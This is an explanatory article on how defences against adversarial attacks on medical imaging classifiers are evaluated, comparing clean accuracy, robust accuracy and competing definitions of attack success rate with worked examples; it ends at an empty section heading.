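# Measuring defences against adversarial attacks on medical imaging models: the metrics and why they disagree

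## How diagnostic models are attacked, defended and tested

An adversarial attack on a medical imaging model is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the model give a wrong answer but that a doctor would usually not notice. The models are neural networks that produce a diagnosis from an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of skin. Researchers have attacked them in laboratory tests since about 2018 and have proposed many defences, but they have not agreed on how to score which defence works best. Some count the images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Others count the attacks that succeed, or measure how well the model still ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. These scores can rank the same defences differently.

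Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, list misdiagnosis and insurance fraud among the dangers of adversarial attacks, but concede that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out such an attack on a working diagnostic system. Testing models against these attacks is useful even if one never happens, because the tests measure how badly a model can fail within stated limits.

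### From scan to diagnosis

A digital scan is a grid of pixels, each stored in the common 8-bit format as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels is therefore 50,176 numbers. The usual model for such images is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match an edge gives a large sum wherever the image has such an edge. The sums form a new grid, to which the next layer applies its own filters. Early layers respond to edges and texture, and later layers respond to larger shapes. The last layer gives one number, called a logit, for each possible diagnosis.

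If only one diagnosis can apply, as when a model sorts a skin lesion into one of seven types, a function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When a model must choose one diagnosis, its answer is the one with the highest probability. Chest X-rays are harder because one patient can have several diseases at once. The model therefore gives each disease its own probability between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the disease counts as present. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested models with 18 such outputs in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, a 2023 workshop paper, and the best threshold differs between diseases.

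Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For each training image, a program computes the loss and its gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The program then changes the weights slightly so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the pixels, and change the pixels slightly so that the loss rises. This works equally well on vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

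### Adversarial examples and the budget

Dong and colleagues give the standard definition. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model $f$, an adversarial example is an image $\hat{x}$ such that

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $d$ is a measure of distance. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the tester allows. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$.

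Testers state the budget as a fraction of the pixel range. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, every pixel may change by up to eight grey levels at the same time, so a pixel with the value 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used budgets from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which they call clearly visible. A budget of 8/255 equals eight grey levels only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Many programs rescale them to run from −1 to 1, where 8/255 is four grey levels, so a budget stated without its scale is ambiguous by a factor of two.

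A change of a few grey levels can overturn a diagnosis. The best-known explanation, given by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, is that a network behaves almost linearly over small distances, so tiny effects add up. If moving pixel $i$ by one unit changes the loss by $g_i$, an attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. For a 224 × 224 image, that sum has 50,176 terms. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the loss mostly cancel. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites measurements in which attacks with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level per pixel, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI.

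### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions that also covers what the attacker knows and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A transfer attack requires neither the target's weights nor its outputs. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model, called the surrogate, and it often works on the target too. These terms are not used consistently in the literature. Curl and colleagues use "black-box" for what is strictly a transfer attack, and Ghamizi and colleagues use "graybox" for an attacker who has only the target's dataset.

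Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one, such as "pneumothorax" for an image of a healthy chest.

White-box tests estimate the worst case, so they remain informative even though, as Ghamizi and colleagues argue, an outsider is unlikely to have both a particular hospital's model and its data. A defence that works only if the attacker does not know the model may fail once the model leaks.

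When there is a defence, the threat model must also specify whether the attacker knows about it. An attack designed around a known defence is called an adaptive attack. For example, if a filter cleans the image before it reaches the model, the attacker computes the gradient through both the filter and the model.

### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

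$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each. After every step it pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to the limit, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\hat{x}^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\right)$$

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs a fixed set of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that only queries the model for its outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four.

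AutoAttack sets its step sizes automatically, which leaves testers less room to run it badly, though they still choose the budget. PGD with few steps can miss adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD remain common in medical work. According to a survey cited in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, researchers favour gradient-based attacks because they are the most effective.

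### Families of defence

Adversarial training has received the most attention. During training, a program attacks the model at every round and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Dong and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the most harmful change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low despite that change. Dong and colleagues describe adversarial training as generally preserving performance on unaltered images, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a frequent trade-off between robustness and overall accuracy. For this reason alone, testers have to score a defended model both with and without an attack.

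Image cleaning puts a filter, such as a denoiser, in front of the unchanged model to remove the perturbation. In medical images, the region that determines the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels, and Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning can remove the evidence of disease along with the perturbation.

Other researchers change the architecture, either by adding components that suppress noise inside the network or by choosing a more robust design. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares several designs on skin images under AutoAttack, which reduced the lightweight networks' accuracy to 0–7%.

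Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities a first network outputs, instead of on hard labels. This flattens the gradients an attacker would follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that better attacks get past it, which is one reason testers now distrust defences that only make gradients hard to use.

A detector is a separate classifier that labels each incoming image as genuine or attacked. It does not correct the diagnosis, but a hospital could send flagged scans to a radiologist. Detectors are scored on the share of attacks they catch and the share of genuine scans they wrongly flag. These measures have no direct equivalent for an adversarially trained model.

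### From trained model to reported number

Most tests have the same steps, and at each step the tester makes a choice that can change the final number. Curl and colleagues document their choices in enough detail to follow.

1. The data. They took four public collections, covering tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays, and resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. The model and its training. They used seven networks with weights from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, "without fine-tuning". Taken literally, this means that the networks never trained on the medical labels and would have misread many images before any attack.
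3. The threat model. The attacker wants any wrong answer and has full access to a surrogate. Testing each surrogate on itself as well gave a white-box result.
4. The attack and its settings. They ran seven attacks, among them FGSM and PGD, and set the iterative ones to ten steps.
5. The budget. They used five, between 2/255 and 32/255.
6. The images that count. They attacked the whole test set and defined attack success rate as the percentage of inputs that the model misclassifies afterwards. An image that the model had already misread can therefore count as a success. Other testers attack only the images that the model first got right.
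7. The metric and the averaging. They computed success rate and accuracy, plus three measures of how far the image had changed, and then averaged over many runs.

Four datasets, five budgets, seven attacks and 25 pairs of surrogate and target make 3,500 combinations, and a smaller paper could have reported any one of them as its main result. The success rates deserve suspicion here, because if the networks misclassified most images before the attack, a high rate is little evidence that the attack was effective.

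Anyone testing a defence should also consider whether the attack was adaptive and report how much the score might vary with another sample of patients. Authors often leave this estimate out even in ordinary performance studies. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examines the 2023 papers of MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing, and finds that more than half report no uncertainty for their performance figures.

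### What published studies report

Ghamizi and colleagues collected 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers, published between 2018 and 2021, and recorded how each had run its test. Sorted by metric, their list looks like this:

| Metrics in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6 |
| Accuracy and AUC | 3 |
| Attack success rate only | 2 |
| Attack success rate and confusion matrix | 1 |
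| Attack success rate, AUC and accuracy | 1 |
| AUC only | 1 |
| Loss only | 1 |
| None listed | 1 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, and a confusion matrix shows which labels the model mistakes for which. The study without a metric concerns a detector. Of the 120 possible pairs among the sixteen studies, 65 have no metric in common. Some of those pairs would share a metric if every study defined success rate as one minus accuracy under attack, as Ghamizi and colleagues do, but not all of them do.

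Each of the 16 studies used a single chest X-ray dataset, nine used a single architecture, and only five went beyond the white-box setting. Fourteen included a potentially strong attack such as PGD, but with very few steps and a limited budget. None used AutoAttack, partly because it came out only in 2020.

There is even less evidence on defences. Nine of the studies tested none, five tested defences that Ghamizi and colleagues class as weak or already broken, and two tested strong ones. The classification is their own judgement, and three of the five studies in the weak or broken group also involved some form of adversarial training. Of the two studies with a strong defence, one reported only AUC and the other reported success rate, AUC and accuracy, so readers can compare them only on AUC.

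Nobody seems to have repeated this count for medical imaging as a whole in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 274 records by the kind of robustness each addressed. Adversarial attacks are one of its eight kinds and account for 22% of the applications that used images. The review describes the metrics in a supplement but doesn't tally them in the main results, and its search ended in March 2023. So the figures for chest X-rays, though small and dated, remain the best available.

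Individual papers since then do not suggest that reporting has converged. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses AutoAttack at 4/255 and reports balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. It also gives AUC results in an appendix, which show the same overall trends. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* reports a "performance retention rate" of more than 90% for a chest X-ray defence. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* uses a "recovery rate", the fraction of the performance lost to the attack that the defence restores.

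Recovery rate and retention can differ for the same defence. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on clean images, 0.40 under attack and 0.60 under attack with a defence. The recovery rate is 50%, because the defence restores half of the 0.40 lost to the attack. If retention means the share of the clean score that remains under attack with the defence, it is 75%.

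## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure

Recovery rate and retention are ratios of two simpler scores: accuracy without an attack and accuracy under one. For a test set of $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the clean accuracy of a model $f$ is the share of unaltered images that it classifies correctly:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

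The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy has a stricter statement in the brackets:

$$A_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy counts an image as wrong if any perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ makes the model misclassify it. The permitted perturbations include $\delta = 0$, which leaves the image unchanged, so an image that the model misclassifies without any attack also counts as wrong. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. The two are equal at $\epsilon = 0$, and robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows.

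Nobody can try every perturbation of an image with 50,176 pixels, so testers run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines this share as accuracy against that attack. It is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Accuracy against an attack can even exceed clean accuracy. In the medical benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a different team, one defended model classified 55.0% of unaltered retinal photographs correctly and 55.8% of the same photographs after a transfer attack. The difference is about two images out of 240, which the attack had accidentally pushed towards the correct answer.

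Both formulas compare the model's answer with the correct label. Some researchers instead compare it with the model's answer for the original image and count any change as an error. This measures stability, and Wang, Webb and Rainforth object in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) that a network can pass such a test by always making the same wrong prediction. They also describe a stricter definition that uses the correct label of the altered image, but testers can rarely apply it because nobody has labelled the altered images. Robust accuracy assumes that the original label still holds.

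*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that making a model more stable lowers its accuracy on perturbed inputs if its original accuracy is below one half. Suppose a two-class model is right on 40% of images, and a perturbation flips right and wrong answers equally often. If 70% of the answers stay the same, accuracy after the perturbation is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%. If 90% stay the same, it is only 42%, because fewer of the wrong answers are corrected. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because an image the model first got wrong still counts as wrong even if the perturbation corrects the answer.

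Robust accuracy does not measure how many perturbations succeed on an image. An image that the model misclassifies under one perturbation in a billion counts the same as one it misclassifies under any noise. Wang and colleagues imagine a diagnostic network that withstands every perturbation on 80% of images but often fails under ordinary scanner noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if its robust accuracy is much lower. That preference is reasonable if the danger is noisy equipment, but the worst case matters more if the danger is an attacker.

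### Natural error and boundary error

An image can count against robust accuracy in two ways. Either the model misreads the unaltered image, or it reads that image correctly but some permitted perturbation changes the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of images in the first group the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

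$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is $1 - A_{\text{rob}}$ and the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is $1 - A_{\text{clean}}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{rob}}$$

Boundary error counts the correctly classified images that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, the set of points in the space of all possible images where the model's answer changes.

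*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made training against PGD a standard defence, tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes. An undefended network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Its natural error was therefore 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for the undefended network, and its boundary error under that attack was 41.5%.

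A defence can lower either natural error or boundary error while raising the other, because natural error depends on which side of the boundary an image lies and boundary error depends on how far away the boundary is. Suppose 30 healthy images lie just on one side and 10 diseased images just on the other. The model classifies all 40 correctly, but they all count as boundary errors because they lie within the attack budget of the boundary. If training moves the boundary past the diseased images and well away from the healthy ones, the 30 healthy images become robustly correct and the 10 diseased ones become natural errors, which are missed diagnoses. Robust accuracy gains 30 images and clean accuracy loses 10.

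Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of this using an artificial task. Each "image" is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive over successive intervals of length $\epsilon$. They compare the best possible ordinary classifier, which labels every interval correctly, with one that always predicts "positive".

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
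|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intervals | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The perfect classifier fails under attack because every point lies within $\epsilon$ of an interval with the other label. The altered point belongs to that other class, so the attack changes the correct label as well as the classifier's answer. If images with different labels always lay more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier could give every point within $\epsilon$ of an image that image's label, and its clean and robust errors would both be zero. The example proves that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can exist. Whether one exists for chest X-rays or skin photographs depends on how close together their classes lie.

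Zhang and colleagues also turned the decomposition into a training method, TRADES, which several medical studies use. With two labels written as $y = \pm 1$, a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the answer, and a penalty function $\phi$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\right]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the answers before and after the attack, even if the original answer was wrong. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the interval task, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that follows the intervals, and a $\lambda$ near zero leads to the one that always answers "positive". A published TRADES result is one point on the curve produced by varying $\lambda$, so another defence may beat it only because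 it strikes a different balance.

### The argument that robustness costs clean accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that making a model robust can unavoidably lower its clean accuracy, even with perfect training. Their proof uses an artificial two-class task with labels +1 and −1 and relies on four premises.

1. Ordinary training exploits every feature that helps to predict the label, however weakly.
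2. Many weak features together can predict better than one strong feature. In the task, a strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1, whose mean lies only a distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the average of the weak features has the correct sign in more than 99% of cases.
3. A small budget is enough to reverse the weak features. A shift of $2\eta$ moves each mean to the wrong side of zero, and the average is then right less than 1% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, $2\eta$ is only 0.06, far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.
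4. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and nothing else in the data is both robust and informative.

It follows that, for a budget of at least $2\eta$, every classifier obeys

$$A_{\text{rob}} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1 - A_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. At $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

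The factor of 19 arises because attacked images can look the same as unaltered images from the other class. After an attack, a typical image has a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones, which makes it identical to an unaltered image from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, it has to get some of those unusual unaltered images right, and it then misclassifies the matching attacked images, which outnumber them by 95 to 5. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both metrics. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier, adversarial training finds this solution, while ordinary training ends above 99% clean accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy.

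The first three premises have good evidence behind them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* found that models relying on nonrobust features fell to 0% under AutoAttack, while adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy. The fourth premise matters most. If the robust features in a mammogram were sufficient for a perfect diagnosis, $p$ would be 1 and the bound would disappear, but nobody knows $p$ for any real diagnostic task. People seem to show that vision can be both robust and accurate, though Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the fragile features.

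### Whether more data or larger models reduce the cost

Some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from too little training data. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a network reached 97% robust accuracy on its training images but only 47% on new ones, a gap that more images might narrow. But in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the attacked images served as extra examples. As the training set grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss. In their artificial task, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains even with unlimited data.

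Model size matters for robust accuracy because a decision boundary that stays some distance from every image must be more complex than one that only separates the classes. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the usual finding that robust accuracy keeps rising with model size after the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained models has levelled off. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about worst-case attacks.

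Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the effects of training data and model size together. With 300 million synthetic training images, their best model reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. They predict that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. In a small test with human viewers, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, which may explain the limit. If so, part of the remaining shortfall comes from the metric, which counts a sensible answer to a changed image as an error.

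Theory also gives some support to larger models. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that if the class of models is rich enough, the robust boundary stays within a distance of the ideal boundary proportional to $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. They measure accuracy by this distance, so a small loss of accuracy can still mean many misclassified patients if many of them lie near the boundary.

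More data and larger models improve robust accuracy, but they have not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of undefended models than early ones did, though the gap is still substantial. In the medical benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a large network scored higher than a small one on both metrics, but in eight of ten comparisons it lost more percentage points of clean accuracy to adversarial training.

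### The constant classifier

A model that gives every image the same answer is useless for diagnosis, which makes it a good test of a metric. No perturbation changes its answer, so its boundary error is zero at any budget. If a share $\pi_k$ of the test images belongs to the class $k$ that it always names, then

$$A_{\text{clean}} = A_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon) = \pi_k \quad \text{for every } \epsilon$$

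In a two-class task, a model that always predicts the more common class scores at least 50% on both clean and robust accuracy, because that class makes up at least half of the images. On a screening set where 5% of patients have the disease, the model scores 95% on both.

Published defences do not always beat a program that ignores the image and always gives the more common label. Dong and colleagues tested five kinds of adversarial training on two-class versions of a retinal and a skin image dataset. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the highest of the ten robust accuracies was 49.2%, which is lower than such a program would score.

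Adversarial training can produce a model that always predicts the same class. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, this happened to small networks trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, although the same networks learned the task well under ordinary training.

Imbalanced test sets make the problem worse. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies a task in which the data in each class follow a bell curve. One classifier is best on both metrics when the two classes are equally common, but a trade-off is unavoidable when one class is more common, whatever the model or the amount of data.

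One of their examples translates easily into medical terms. Suppose each scan reduces to a single score, which averages −1 for healthy patients and +1 for diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1. One patient in five has the disease, and an attacker can shift any score by 0.5. The model reports disease above some threshold. The best threshold for clean accuracy is 0.69, and the best for robust accuracy is 1.39, as if healthy patients outnumbered diseased ones by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The formulas give these results:

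| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Diseased patients found without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Threshold 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| Always "healthy" | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

The constant classifier has higher robust accuracy than the model that finds 62% of the diseased patients. The model with the highest robust accuracy finds barely half as many as that model, yet its clean accuracy is only 2.5 points lower. Dobriban and colleagues show that, with three classes, a classifier can improve its robust accuracy by never predicting the middle class. A model that grades a disease as mild, moderate or severe could do the same by never answering "moderate".

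Clean accuracy alone is no better a guide, because it doesn't measure boundary error. In the medical benchmark, the undefended network correctly classified 71.3% of the unaltered retinal photographs, more than any defended version, but none under AutoAttack at 8/255. Reporting both clean and robust accuracy reveals that failure and shows how much of the robust error is natural error. To detect a model that gives every image the same label, readers also need the share of the most common class and the accuracy within each class, or a score such as balanced accuracy, which is 50% for any such model in a two-class task.

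## Attack success rate and its competing definitions

Clean and robust accuracy count the images that a model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) counts the images on which the attacker succeeds, but researchers disagree about what counts as a success and which images belong in the denominator. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes ASR as the percentage of attacks that make a model misclassify. It doesn't specify how to treat images that the model misclassified before the attack. For a model that errs often, that choice can change the result by 20 percentage points or more.

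### Four counts

Suppose a tester attacks $N$ images and sorts them by whether the model was right before and after the attack:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | $a$ | $b$ |
| Wrong before | $c$ | $d$ |

Clean accuracy is $(a+b)/N$ and accuracy under attack is $(a+c)/N$. The simplest version of ASR is the share of all images that are wrong after the attack:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{b+d}{N} = 1 - \frac{a+c}{N}$$

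Ghamizi and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as one minus accuracy under attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) says that ASR measured over all images gives the same information as robust accuracy, but from the attacker's side.

This version is weak because $d$ includes images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. In tests by Curl and colleagues, whose networks had never been trained on the medical labels, six transfer attacks all had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. Random guessing would misclassify 80% of images in a task with five classes and 89% in a task with nine, without any attack.

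Dong and colleagues, in their 2019 benchmark on everyday photographs, count only the images that the model first classified correctly. This gives the conditional ASR:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the same formula to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors.

Other researchers ignore the correct label and count every image for which the model changes its answer. They usually call the result the fooling ratio or fooling rate:

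$$\text{FR} = \frac{b + c + d'}{N}$$

Here $d'$ is the part of $d$ in which the model switches from one wrong answer to another. In a two-class task $d'$ is zero, because there is only one wrong answer. Papers use the name "fooling rate" for different formulas. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image classifiers, uses it for the conditional ASR, calculated for each class and averaged.

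### A worked example

Suppose model A classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 540 after it. Model B classifies 700 correctly before and 490 after. Assume for now that the attack never corrects a wrong answer, so $c = 0$. Model A then has $a = 540$, $b = 360$ and $d = 100$, and model B has $a = 490$, $b = 210$ and $d = 300$.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
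| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Accuracy under attack | 54% | 49% | A |
| ASR over all images | 46% | 51% | A |
| Conditional ASR | 40% | 30% | B |
| Fooling ratio, if there are two classes | 36% | 21% | B |

A hospital should prefer model A, which is right more often both with and without the attack. Model B has the lower conditional ASR because it keeps a larger fraction of its correct answers, but it had fewer before the attack. A model that gives every image the same answer has a conditional ASR of zero.

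Conditional ASR also compares the two models on different images. Suppose model A correctly classifies all of model B's 700 images and another 200 that are harder. If the attack succeeds on all 200 harder images, its other 160 successes are among the 700 that both models classified correctly. On those shared images, conditional ASR is 23% for model A and 30% for model B, so model A does better. Testers comparing defences by conditional ASR could avoid this problem by counting only the images that every model classified correctly before the attack.

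Conditional ASR is much safer for comparing attacks on a single model, because every attack is scored on the same images, those the model originally classified correctly. A higher rate means that the attack made the model misclassify more of them.

With three or more classes, the fooling ratio in this example depends on how often each model switches from one wrong answer to another, which none of the other scores measure. Model A's ratio lies between 36% and 46%, and model B's between 21% and 51%. Either model could therefore score better, although these switches don't change the number of correct diagnoses.

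### Software and repeated attacks

Testers often inherit a definition of ASR from their software. If a model already misclassifies an image, the attack library Foolbox returns the image as an adversarial example at distance 0, without attacking it, according to Foolbox's *FAQ*. A tester who counts everything that Foolbox returns as adversarial gets the ASR over all images.

Including images that the model misreads before any attack also affects the median size of the perturbation needed to fool it. These images need no perturbation, so if they make up more than half of the test set and the tester counts them as zeros, the median is zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists this median among the success criteria that are incompatible with an ASR at a fixed budget.

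The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics* distinguishes "robust" accuracy, which covers all attacked images, from "adversarial" accuracy, which covers only those the model first classified correctly. It suggests that the difference between clean accuracy and either one indicates robustness. For model B, however, adversarial accuracy is 490/700, or 70%, the same as its clean accuracy. The difference is zero, as if the attack had failed, even though it made the model misclassify 210 of those 700 images. The comparison is misleading because the two accuracies have different denominators. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also uses the term "adversarial accuracy", but divides by all images, which gives 49% for model B.

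A tester who runs several attacks must also decide how to combine their results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

Some researchers also exclude attacks that a detector would catch. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* multiplies the ASR by the share of attacked images that a detector misses. If 90% of attacks fool the model and the detector misses 10% of attacked images, the result is 9%. A robust model with no detector could get the same score as this very fragile model with a good detector.

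### Deriving conditional ASR from the two accuracies

Many papers report only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Readers can try to recover the conditional ASR by dividing one by the other:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}} = 1 - \frac{a+c}{a+b} = \frac{b-c}{a+b}$$

This equals the conditional ASR, $b/(a+b)$, if $c$ is zero. For model A it gives the correct value, 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 40%. If the attack turns some wrong answers into right ones, the result is too low by $c/(a+b)$.

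*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* makes the relation exact by attacking only the images the model already classified correctly and counting the rest as wrong. The relation is also exact for robust accuracy in the strict sense, because the permitted perturbations include leaving the image unchanged. It isn't guaranteed to be exact for accuracy against one particular attack.

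An attack that moves an image away from the model's own answer, whatever the correct label, is especially likely to correct errors. In a two-class task, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Transfer attacks can also correct errors by accident. In the medical benchmark where accuracy on retinal photographs rose from 55.0% to 55.8% under attack, the formula gives a success rate of about −1.5%, although a share of images cannot be negative. Someone could also correct errors deliberately to make a flawed model look good when it is checked. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) calls an input altered in this way a "hypocritical example" and reports that such inputs are easy to find.

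The effect can be large in medical tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, tested a two-class melanoma model with perturbations produced by a second network. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 30.1% on the validation images, and its fooling ratio was 71.2%. With two classes, these three numbers determine all four counts:

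$$\frac{b-c}{N} = 87.5\% - 30.1\% = 57.4\%, \qquad \frac{b+c}{N} = 71.2\%$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives $b/N = 64.3\%$ and $c/N = 6.9\%$. The attack therefore corrected more than half of the 12.5% of images that the model originally misread. The conditional ASR is 64.3/87.5, or 73%, while the formula based on the two accuracies gives 66%.

### Problems with published fooling ratios

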